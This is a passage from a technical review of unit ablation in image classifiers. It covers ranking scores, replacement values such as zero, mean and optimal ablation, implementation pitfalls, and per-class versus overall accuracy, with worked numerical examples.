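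All these pruning results concern the loss, the training error over all classes, so they don't guarantee a good shortlist for a single class such as hens or ski resorts. The gradient of the loss also shrinks as the network learns its training images, and *RePr* (2018) reports that the score agrees less with the effect of actually removing units as training converges. This is another reason to use the margin.

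Work on language models shows that the estimate can be too inaccurate to rely on alone. Researchers there use the same approximation, called attribution patching, to predict the effect of swapping an activation for its value on another input. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. *AtP\** (2024) traces many missed components to attention, a step that weights parts of the input and levels off much like the example above.

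In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) proposed a check based on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. They divide the size of the omitted curvature term by the size of the estimate, and distrust the estimate when this ratio is near 1. In the levelling-off example the ratio is 0.081 / 0.09 = 0.9, so the check would flag the unit. Adding the omitted term only raises the estimate from 0.09 to 0.171, which is why they also offer a version that works in several small steps.

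They tested only language models, and the check doesn't transfer directly to most convolutional classifiers. With ReLU, the operation that sets negative totals to zero, the class score is made of straight pieces, so it has no curvature except where they join. For max(a − 1, 0) at a = 1.1, the ratio is 0, which would indicate a perfect estimate, but the estimate is eleven times too large. In a classifier, it is simpler to remove the doubtful units and measure the effect.

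### Weight size

The size of a filter's weights takes the least computation to score because it needs no images, but without images it can't distinguish one class from another. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, multiplying a filter's weights and constant by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on that channel by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes the filter look ten times as important.

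*Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) directly tests whether weight size indicates importance. They trained LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, which has 60,000 images in 100 classes. Their "neurons" are single weights, not filters. A 3 × 3 filter that reads 512 channels contains 4,608 weights, so zeroing one is a far smaller change than removing a unit.

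They ranked the weights by absolute size and divided them into tenths. On CIFAR-10, slightly more than 25% of the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by effect on accuracy. Chance would give 10%, so size partly predicts importance, but most of the large weights were not among the most important. They cautioned that zeroing one weight in a ResNet changes accuracy by little more than noise.

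They also disturbed each tenth of the weights as a group. Adding a small constant to the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45.2 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for a random tenth. Dividing the weights lowered it by 79.3 points, compared with 3.3, but division changes large weights more than small ones, so addition gives a fairer comparison.

Finally, Chen and colleagues set each tenth of the weights to zero, froze it there and retrained the remaining weights for 20 epochs (passes over the training data). The networks recovered from the loss of any tenth except the one containing the largest weights. It is unclear how far accuracy fell in that case, because the abstract puts it 10–20% below the original, but in the results both ResNets drop to about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance. When they divided the top tenth more finely, the lasting damage came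 from a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights. They gave no estimates of variation between runs, and acknowledged that removing so many large weights may simply leave the network too little capacity.

Accuracy after retraining can also be a poor measure of what the trained network relied on. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.046 between the gradient-based score of the removed parameters and accuracy after retraining.

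### Correlated units in a sparse model

The lasso selection used by Oramas and colleagues needs no gradients, but it chooses arbitrarily between near-duplicates. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved for a simple case that when two variables are equally good, slightly noisy copies of a hidden signal, the lasso tends to select either one with equal probability and then selects a different signal. Once one copy is selected, the other explains almost nothing that remains.

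Counts over repeated fits can reveal such pairs, since two units that each appear in half of the fits, but almost never together, are probably substitutes. But reading the counts one unit at a time can be misleading. If five snow units are nearly identical, each might appear in 20% of the fits, while a weaker unit with no duplicates appears in 60%. A 50% cut-off would then discard all five snow units. In a simulation with ten copies of the strongest signal, Faletto and Bien found that many weaker variables had higher counts than the copies.

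Their remedy is to group correlated variables and count a fit whenever it selects any member of the group, which would give the snow units 100%. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) avoids fixed groups by measuring how well the selected variables can reproduce the one in question. In its synthetic example with a cut-off of 80%, ordinary counting kept no variables, grouping kept 8 and its method kept 12, with prediction errors of 17.38, 9.20 and 0.32. The method also returns several equally good lists instead of one. For ablation, this means carrying the whole group forward and removing its members both singly and together.

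### Ranking on one set of images and testing on another

Whichever score is used to rank the units, the damage should be measured on different images, because picking the largest of many noisy results exaggerates it. If removing any one of 512 units had no real effect, but chance typically moved each measured accuracy by 2 points, the unit with the largest measured drop would still show a drop of about 6 points. On fresh images, its average drop would be zero. ImageNet has about 1,000 training images per class that can be used for ranking, which leaves all 50 validation images per class for measuring the damage.

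*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) follows this rule with a ranking set of one image. It ranks channels by their preference for the tail in a photograph of a Birman cat, fixes the order, and then removes channels on the Birman test images. Through the middle of the range of removals, removing the lowest-ranked channels first preserved more of the network's confidence than removing channels at random, so the ranking carried over to other images of the class.

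One can also remove a random sample of the rejected units to estimate how many important ones the shortlist missed, since fresh images don't show this. If 50 of 512 units are shortlisted, and 2 of 50 randomly chosen rejected units turn out to matter, the shortlist has probably missed about 18.

| Score | Cost | What it misses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation × difference in class weights | One forward pass per image | Rivals left out of the comparison | Last convolutional layer, followed by average pooling and one linear layer |
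| Activation × gradient of the margin | One forward and one backward pass per image, for all layers | Units whose effect has levelled off | First search through earlier layers |
| Conductance | One forward and one backward pass per step per image | Effects that don't show up between the black image and the photograph | When units may have levelled off or duplicate each other |
| Mean activation | One forward pass per image | Whether later layers use the unit, and in which direction | Discarding units that are silent on the class |
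| Weight size | No images | Differences between classes | Only when no images are available |
| Sparse linear model, repeated on subsets | One forward pass per image, plus the regressions | Near-duplicates, unless counted as a group | When gradients are unavailable |
| Removing every unit | One partial forward pass per unit per image | Units that others can replace | One class, or a late layer |

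## Removing a unit: what to put in its place

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with another value, because the next layer's weighted sum still requires a number in the unit's place. Setting the activation to zero is also a substitution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The damage from an ablation therefore depends partly on the value substituted.

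### The common replacements

Let a(x) be the unit's activation on image x, and let f(x, v) be the network's output when an experimenter replaces that activation with v and runs the later layers as usual. The intact network's output is then f(x) = f(x, a(x)). If the unit is a channel, a(x) and v are whole activation maps.

- Zero ablation computes f(x, 0). It needs no data.
- Mean ablation computes f(x, ā), where ā = (1/N) Σ a(x_i). One pass over N reference images gives the mean of every unit in the network.
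- Resample ablation computes f(x, a(x′)), where x′ is another image drawn at random. One draw can be unlucky, so it is best to repeat the test with several draws and average the damage.
- Optimal ablation computes f(x, a\*), where a\* is the constant that does the least damage on average. Finding it takes a search.
- Added noise computes f(x, a(x) + ε), where ε is a random number with mean zero. Morcos and colleagues scaled its variance to each unit's own variance, so that quiet and loud units received comparable disturbances.

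*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls an ablation total if the replacement doesn't depend on the image. The first four methods are total. Adding noise is not, because the replacement still includes a(x), so the noise obscures the unit's information without removing it.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) describes peak ablation, which sorts a unit's activations into bins and replaces the unit's output with the value of the fullest bin. For a unit that is inactive on most images, that value is zero.

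### Two units with opposite results

Suppose one unit outputs 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5. Replacing its output with zero changes it on only 5% of images, while replacing it with the mean changes it on all of them. Suppose a second unit's outputs are spread evenly between 8 and 12, so its mean is 10. Replacing its output with zero changes it by at least 8 on every image, while replacing it with the mean never changes it by more than 2.

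| Unit | Replacement | Images changed | Largest change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly silent | Zero | 5% | 10 | 5.0 |
| Mostly silent | Mean | 100% | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| Mostly silent | Resample | 9.5% | 10 | 9.5 |
| Always active | Zero | 100% | 12 | 101.3 |
| Always active | Mean | 100% | 2 | 1.3 |
| Always active | Resample | nearly 100% | 4 | 2.7 |

The last column follows a simple rule. If a unit has mean μ and variance σ², replacing it with a constant c gives an average squared change of

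σ² + (μ − c)²

The first term is the variation that any constant removes. The second is a shift that the experimenter adds, and it is zero only when the constant is the mean. Resampling gives 2σ² because the substitute varies as much as the original. On the mostly silent unit, resampling also replaces a 0 with a 10 in 4.75% of runs. This amounts to a false detection, which neither constant produces.

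Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, used the first term to choose which neurons to remove from an image classifier. In DeiT-Base, an ImageNet classifier built from attention layers instead of convolutions, they replaced the least variable 20% of hidden neurons with their mean activations. Accuracy fell from 81.73% to 80.87% without retraining. When they replaced 55% of the neurons, it fell to 57.58%. Because they chose the neurons best suited to replacement by a mean, the 20% result is weak evidence about units that vary a lot.

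*Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (Evci, 2018) similarly defines a unit as dead if replacing its output with its mean barely changes the loss. A unit that always outputs 10 is therefore dead, even though setting it to zero could greatly increase the loss.

### Which replacement does more damage in practice

Morcos and colleagues compared replacing channels' activations with zero and with their mean in convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, tracking accuracy as they removed more channels. Using the mean reduced accuracy significantly more, so they used zero in all their other ablations, including those behind their result on class selectivity.

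In language models the result is usually the reverse. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) reduced GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to the parts it needs to complete three-letter acronyms. They could remove at most about 20% of the model with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed, but with mean ablation they removed a third and kept 100% accuracy on their validation set. They suggested that a zero is more likely than a mean to give later components values outside the range they normally receive.

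*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) keeps a small set of connections in a language model, called a circuit, and replaces everything else. Circuits retained an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 when the rest was replaced with its average values (mean ablation), but accuracy collapsed almost completely in the larger models when the rest was set to zero.

There are exceptions. In a similar test in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), 33% of predictions survived when everything outside the circuit was replaced with zeros, compared with 5% for means and 3% for resampled values. When the experiment replaced the circuit itself, the results of the three methods differed by at most seven percentage points. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) removes a group of components that a language model uses for a modified kind of addition. Replacing them with zeros, means or a substitute chosen for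 each input eliminated the behaviour in all three cases.

Sparsity may explain the split, though this is a guess. Because of ReLU, many channels in a convolutional network output zero on most images. Morcos and colleagues warned that setting a unit to a value it rarely takes would probably do drastic harm, and the mean can be such a value. A unit that outputs 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5, which it never outputs. If an experimenter removes 40 such units that fire independently, setting them to zero leaves 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% of images unaffected, while setting them to their means affects every image. The components that researchers usually ablate in language models don't end in a ReLU, so there is no reason to expect their outputs to be zero.

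Replacing a unit's activation with its mean causes a smaller average squared change than replacing it with zero, even if the unit is mostly inactive. The guess that sparsity favours zero therefore holds only if many small changes do more harm than a few large ones. The small changes might instead partly cancel, since the next layer's weights have mixed signs. A direct test would record how often each channel is inactive and check whether zeroing does less harm for the channels that are inactive most often.

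*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models trained to reason, gives a practical argument for setting a component's output to zero. Mean ablation often showed only weak differences between groups of components, while zeroing produced larger effects. But zeroing also removes the component's average output, so a large effect may come from that shift rather than from the loss of information the component carries about the input. *Thinking Sparks!* therefore treats such an effect only as evidence that the model needs the component in place.

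### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start by asking how well the network could have done without the component if everything else stayed the same. They divide the damage from a replacement into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the image. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the substitute. This false information may make the network treat the image as a different one, or it may conflict with the other units and put the later layers into states that never arose in training.

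They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two inputs, two labels and one component that determines the output. If the component's information is removed, a sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Resampling can instead give the component its value from the other input, which makes the network certain of the wrong label and the loss infinite.

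To keep spoofing low, they choose the constant

a\* = argmin_v E_x [ L(f(x, v), f(x)) ]

where E_x is the average over images and L measures how far the altered output is from the intact one. For a classifier, L can be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k), with p the intact probabilities and q the altered ones. The average loss that remains at a\* is the optimal ablation's loss gap.

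No total ablation can have a smaller gap than replacing the unit with the best constant. Let g(v) be the average loss when the replacement is v for every image. A random replacement that is independent of the image gives an average of g over the values it takes, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value of g. For the mostly silent unit, suppose g(0) = 0.2 and g(10) = 1.2. Resampling inserts 0 in 95% of runs and 10 in the rest, so its average loss is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.25. The constant 0 gives 0.2, and the loss for some other constant may be lower still. If another total ablation has a larger gap than the best constant, the excess must be spoofing, because the best constant carries no information about the image either.

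There is no general formula for a\*. Li and Janson start at the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent on small batches. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives workable settings: a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 20, at most 1,000 steps, and early stopping after 150 steps without improvement in validation loss. For a single channel filled with one number, a search by hand is enough. Trying 21 values across the unit's range takes 21 times as much computation as zeroing, which is manageable for a shortlist of units.

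The best constant, a\*, is the mean if the later layers are linear in the unit and L is the squared distance between outputs. This covers the class scores of a network whose last channels pass through average pooling and one linear layer, but not its probabilities, because softmax isn't linear. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) also derives the mean as the best constant under certain conditions on the loss, including that its gradients with respect to the unit's activation average to zero.

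Li and Janson's main results come from GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They ablated 156 components one at a time. For the median component, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the gap from zeroing, 17.7% of the gap from resampling and 33.0% of the gap from using the mean. If the optimal gap is the true effect of deleting a component, most of the gap measured by the older methods was due to spoofing.

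The ranking of components changed too. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little else. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. These figures measure agreement with another ablation method rather than with a known correct ranking. Still, someone who only needs a ranking loses much less by using the mean than by using zero, at least in this model.

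Li and Janson also re-examined circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. Under the older methods, a computer search found smaller circuits with losses 70–85% below those of the hand-made ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size were only 29% and 42% better on the two tasks. Li and Janson took this as a sign that spoofing had made good circuits look bad. The smaller gap could also arise because optimal ablation of a circuit trains a vector for each of many removed components, and these vectors may repair some of the damage. A single constant in a single channel has far less capacity to do this.

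### Whether the smallest gap is the right target

If a unit always outputs between 8 and 12, zero ablation can make it look important while optimal ablation makes it look unimportant. The network may fail without a value near 10 there, but a constant 10 is the same for hens and churches, so it can't help tell them apart. The small gap under optimal ablation is the right result if we want to know which units carry information about a class.

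The choice of reference images matters more than one would expect from the debate over methods. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) observes that mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the reference data and keep whatever is constant. Suppose a snow unit averages 8 on ski resorts and 0.4 over all classes, and its weight for "ski resort" is 1.5. Replacing it with its ski-resort average leaves 12 points of evidence for "ski resort" in every image, so accuracy on that class may hardly change. Replacing it with its average over all classes leaves 0.6 points.

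Optimal ablation makes this worse. If the experimenter fits the constant on ski resorts alone, the search can raise it to 20, which adds 30 points to the "ski resort" score of any photograph. The altered network then agrees with the intact one on nearly every ski resort, so the unit looks dispensable, but only because the constant itself produces the "ski resort" label. The definition allows this, since the constant is the same for every image in the set.

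Fitting on all classes removes that loophole but weakens the guarantee. The constant is then best on average over 1,000 classes, and a different one might do less damage on ski resorts. The guarantee also covers only the loss, so another constant might reduce accuracy less. Fitting on all classes is still safer, because researchers are more likely to check an overstated effect than a hidden one. Restricting the search to values the unit takes also helps. Otherwise the best constant for a ReLU channel may be negative, which the channel never outputs.

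### Mistakes in carrying it out

The most common shortcut is to set a filter's weights to zero and assume that its output is zero too. With batch normalisation after the convolution, it often isn't. This step computes

y = γ (z − m) / s + β

where z is the convolution's output, m and s are the mean and standard deviation stored during training, γ is the scale and β the shift. With m = −3, s = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0, a filter with no weights has z = 0 and y = (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5. ReLU lets this through, so the "removed" unit outputs 1.5 at every position of every image. If m were +3, the result would be −1.5, ReLU would turn it into 0, and the mistake would go unnoticed.

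Setting only γ to zero leaves the constant β. If the network is left in training mode instead of being switched to evaluation, it computes m from the current batch, and the filter with zeroed weights outputs β instead of 1.5. Overwriting the activation itself, after normalisation and ReLU, avoids these problems. Morcos and colleagues made the same distinction and ablated only activations, not weights.

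The result of mean ablation depends on whether one averages before or after the ReLU. Suppose a unit's total before ReLU is −2 on 95% of images and 10 on the rest. The mean is −1.4, which ReLU turns into 0, so averaging before ReLU is the same as zero ablation here. Averaging after ReLU gives 0.5.

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Suppose a channel carries 4 along the skip path and the block adds 1. Zeroing the block's contribution leaves 4, which removes only what that block added. Zeroing the channel after the addition leaves 0, which also removes everything earlier blocks added to that channel. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that, where components only add to a shared path, zeroing a component is the same as deleting it, and mean ablation is the same as replacing it with a constant. Both points apply to the block's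 contribution before the addition.

Berisha and colleagues remove a unit and add its mean times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases. In their fully connected layers, this gives exactly the same result as overwriting the unit with its mean. In a convolution that pads its input with zeros, the two methods give slightly different values at the edges of the map, because overwriting the channel leaves the padding at zero.

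A channel's map can be replaced with one mean for the whole channel or a separate mean for each position. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a map of separate means may have a bump in the middle, whereas a single mean gives a flat map. Morcos and colleagues used separate means. Li and Janson found a problem with separate means in text, where only the longest sentences reach the last positions. The means there came from so few sentences that they could identify them, so Li and Janson pooled the late positions. Averaging over only a few images carries the same risk. In resampling, the whole map should come from one image, because a map assembled from positions in 49 different photographs would not resemble the map of any real photograph.

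A test of whether the network needs a unit has to replace the values at every position in its channel, because ablating a single position may have little effect. If a 7 × 7 map feeds average pooling, zeroing a position with the value 9.8 lowers the pooled value by only 9.8 / 49 = 0.2. Neighbouring positions also see overlapping parts of the image and may respond to the same object.

### The objection about unfamiliar internal inputs

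The later layers weren't trained with one activation overwritten, so their response may show how the network malfunctions rather than what the unit normally does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push internal activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it lies in directions that have no effect on later layers, but "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use.

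A small example shows how this could mislead an ablation. Suppose two units, a and b, are always equal, at some value between 8 and 12, and a later unit computes max(a − b, 0). On real images the later unit always outputs 0. Zeroing b makes it output between 8 and 12 on every image, which changes whatever it feeds. An experimenter would conclude that b carries vital information, when b only keeps the later unit at 0. If b is replaced with its mean, the later unit still becomes active on about half the images, though its output never exceeds 2. Replacing b with a constant 12 keeps the later unit at 0 on every image, and optimal ablation could find that constant.

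Li and Janson reply that the aim should be to minimise the false signal a replacement value sends to later layers, not to keep the value familiar. The other units in a layer usually determine a unit's value almost completely, so nearly any change produces a combination that never occurred in training. Even a very unusual change does no harm if later layers can't distinguish it, while an ordinary value can send a false signal if it belongs to a different image. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation doesn't eliminate the false signal, since every possible value of a unit may carry some information to later layers.

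Researchers who remove pixels from an image sometimes replace them with values drawn to fit the surrounding pixels, to avoid unnatural inputs. This achieves little inside a network. If the other units nearly determine a(x), a value that fits them will be close to a(x), so the ablation removes almost nothing.

Another option is to train the network with dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, so the later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Morcos and colleagues found that small networks trained this way lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units passed the share dropped in training. But retraining with dropout produces a different network from the one under study. Dropout also encourages the network to spread information over many units, which, as Li and Janson note, makes the role of any one unit harder to isolate.

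A remedy that works for any network would have to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this is hard because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Repeating the test with different replacements partly makes up for this. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits worked slightly better on the kind of input they had been extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation. Under zeroing it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The study concludes that the advantage came from the resampled values.

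For a shortlist of 50 channels, zero and mean ablation together take 100 partial runs per image. If both do similar damage when applied to a channel, the choice of replacement needs no further checking for that channel. If the damage differs, the channel's mean and the share of images on which it is inactive often explain why, and a search for the best constant can then show how much of the damage came from the replacement.

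## Measuring the damage: overall accuracy against accuracy on one class

After ablating a unit, the experimenter runs the ablated and intact networks on the same images and compares their outputs. Researchers measure the difference in five main ways, and some can show damage when others show none.

- Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly.
- Class accuracy is the same share for images of one class, and its fall is the class accuracy drop.
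- The class score is the number the network gives the correct class before softmax.
- The margin over the runner-up is the class score minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the label is right.
- The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, averaged over the images.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, hen and duck, and removing a unit changes its output on three photographs of hens as follows.

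| Photograph | Hen score | Duck score | Margin | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up | 6 → 4 | 2 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 0.02 → 0.02 | right → right |
| In tall grass | 5 → 4 | 2 → 3.5 | 3 → 0.5 | 0.05 → 0.47 | right → right |
| Beside a pond | 3 → 3 | 2.8 → 3.1 | 0.2 → −0.1 | 0.60 → 0.74 | right → wrong |

The close-up loses a third of its hen score, but the duck score falls by the same amount, so the margin between them doesn't change. In the grass photograph the margin shrinks from 3 to 0.5, but the label is still correct, so accuracy stays the same. The pond photograph started with almost no margin, so a change of 0.3 makes its label wrong. The fall in accuracy therefore depends both on how much the unit contributes and on how many images were already close to a wrong answer.

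The loss reflects the change in both the grass and the pond photographs, but it has no upper limit. A photograph with a margin of −10 adds about 10 to the total, roughly as much as 200 photographs with a margin of 3 combined. A few bad failures can therefore dominate the average.

In transformers, which are networks built from attention layers, layer normalisation can also hide a difference in class scores even when the final decision changes, because it rescales a layer's outputs together. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) therefore measures falls in class score for convolutional networks but uses accuracy for transformers.

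Class accuracy can also mislead, because a network that labels every photograph "hen" gets every hen right. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of hens that the network labels as hens and the share of other photographs that it labels as something else. The network that labels everything "hen" scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

For a study of one class, class accuracy and the average margin are useful together. Class accuracy measures how many decisions changed, and the margin measures how close the other decisions came to changing.

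### The case against selective units

Morcos and colleagues measured damage as the increase in loss on test images of all classes together. They studied a digit classifier with two hidden layers, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with true labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. If good networks depend little on any one unit, they may not need units tuned to a single class.

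Their class selectivity index hardly predicted the damage in the digit classifier and correlated negatively with it in the CIFAR-10 network. On ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to ablation and lowered the selectivity of their units.

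Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful. They warned that studying such units, or searching for the image that most activates a unit, could mislead researchers about how a network works. They limited the claim to selectivity for classes because they had not measured selectivity for features such as fur or wheels.

The index also becomes less informative as the number of classes grows. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on each of ten ImageNet bird classes and 0 on the other 990 classes. Its mean output over all classes except the preferred one is 90 / 999, or about 0.09, which gives a selectivity of 0.98 even though the unit responds equally to ten classes. In CIFAR-10, a unit that responds equally to three of the ten classes and not at all to the others scores only 0.64.

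### One unit, a few classes

Later in 2018, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, repeated the experiment but recorded the drop in accuracy for each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and then zeroed one unit at a time.

One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With equal numbers of images per class, the overall drop is the average of the class drops, so a 0.2-point drop over 365 classes is a net total of about 73 points, 38 of them from youth hostels and bedrooms. Because the accuracies are rounded, the net total could be anywhere from about 37 to 110.

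Removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. A unit that responds to trade signs on white backgrounds mattered for classifying ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

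Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed several units together, choosing them by a greedy search. Each step removes the remaining unit whose removal most lowers accuracy on the chosen class. In a layer of 256 units, ten steps take 2,515 trials, whereas testing every set of ten would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁷. Averaged over the classes, accuracy on the chosen class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference. The researchers don't mention using different images to choose the units and to score the result, so the drops measured for the greedy search are probably somewhat too large.

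#### Selectivity, weights and the damaged class

Ablating more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class, as one would expect. It tended to cause a smaller drop in overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found. The sum of a unit's absolute weights was the only attribute associated with larger drops on both measures.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues called the correlation between selectivity and the change in accuracy after ablation particularly strong. But *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, two of whose three authors had worked on the Morcos study, puts it at about −0.22 and calls it relatively weak. It is negative because a drop in accuracy counts as a negative change, and it accounts for only about 5% of the variation (0.22² = 0.048). Some selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant, so selectivity can suggest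 which units to ablate but can't replace ablation.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues then tried to predict which class a unit's removal would damage most. They fitted a simple model to the units of three AlexNets and tested it on two others trained from different random starting weights. Its predictions were correct for 38.67% of units when it used their match to labelled concepts, 38.28% when it used their correlation with class probabilities, and 38.08% when it used class selectivity. Guessing among 365 classes would give 0.27%. The three percentages correspond to 198, 196 and 195 correct predictions for the 512 units in the two test networks, so the differences are negligible.

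#### Random directions as a control

Zeroing any one of 256 numbers might lower accuracy on a few classes, regardless of what that number represents. To test this, Zhou, Sun and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, zeroed one rotated coordinate, and rotated back. Without the zeroing, rotating and rotating back leaves the activations unchanged.

With two units, a and b, one possible rotation gives the coordinates (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If a = 10 and b = 0, zeroing the first coordinate and rotating back gives a = 5 and b = −5. This changes both units instead of setting one to zero. Rotation preserves the sum of the squared activations, so removing each random direction in turn takes away the same total as removing each unit in turn.

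In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, ablating real units did more damage to the worst-hit class than ablating random directions did, though the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. This suggests that damage is concentrated in a few classes because of the units themselves, not because of ablation in general. The control is imperfect because ablating a random direction can produce values such as −5, which a unit followed by ReLU never outputs. But these unfamiliar values should increase the damage from random directions, so if anything they strengthen the result.

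Training methods also affect how much ablation lowers accuracy on one class. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet left its overall accuracy about the same but made the largest class drops smaller in all convolutional layers. Randomly switching off half the channels of the last convolutional layer during training reduced the drops there much further, but it also lowered overall accuracy by 2% and left fewer units that matched a labelled concept. The drops in the layer below grew. An experimenter who finds no damaging unit in one layer should therefore also check the neighbouring layers.

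### How both results can hold

Averaging explains most of the apparent conflict. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points and has no effect on the other 364, overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points. Removing a less selective unit that lowers accuracy on every class by half a point reduces overall accuracy by 0.5 points, more than three times as much. So a selective unit can be critical to one class and still rank near the bottom by its effect on overall accuracy.

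Gains in other classes can completely hide the loss. Suppose a network labels some ducks as hens, partly because one unit raises the hen score. Removing that unit might make the network mislabel 15 more hens but label 15 more ducks correctly, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Correcting such confusions may not be the main source of gains in practice, because Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the classes that improved did so only slightly and had no obvious connection with the removed unit.

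In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) deleted each of the 4,096 units in two fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. In the first of these layers, a unit's selectivity correlated negatively with the increase in loss from deleting it (−0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in VGG-19).

They then took the 597 AlexNet units in that layer that were more selective than the median and whose deletion reduced the total loss. Deleting one of these units increased the loss for its preferred category, by a median of 0.000196 on their scale, and reduced it for the other 999 categories, by a median of 0.000138. The total fell because the small reductions across the other categories outweighed the increase for the preferred one.

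The effects are very small, partly because Kanda and colleagues tested only the five best-classified photographs in each category. Such photographs have large margins, so deleting one unit would rarely change their labels. The experiment shows the direction of the effect on easy images but gives little information about how much accuracy a category would lose.

Selective units had some use as a group. When Kanda and colleagues reduced a layer to 1,000 units, a mixture of selective and less selective units gave better accuracy than either kind alone.

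Combining units from different layers can also produce part of the negative correlation. For example, two units in an early layer might have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them might lower accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two units in a late layer might have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them might lower accuracy by only 1 and 2 points. Removing the more selective unit does more damage within each layer, but higher selectivity goes with less damage across all four units. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

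*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) found that neurons in later layers of small, fully connected networks were more selective. Removing neurons from early layers did more damage, however, because later layers build on their general features. Within a layer, removing more selective neurons did more damage, though this relation was weak in networks with batch normalisation.

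Simpson's paradox cannot explain everything Morcos and colleagues saw, because they still found a negative relation in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network when they calculated correlations one layer at a time. They found none in the later layers. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which might account for some of the difference between their results and those of Amjad and colleagues.

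Even for a single class, choosing units by selectivity can pick the wrong one. *Selectivity considered harmful* notes that when Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed a unit, the class whose accuracy fell was not always the one the unit responded to most strongly. One possible explanation is that removing a unit that responds most strongly to bedrooms may reduce accuracy more on youth hostels, if photographs of youth hostels had smaller margins from the start.

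### Keeping only the important units

In their ski-resort experiment, Bau and colleagues used a larger network, VGG-16, trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on one class in the training images, then measured balanced accuracy on validation images.

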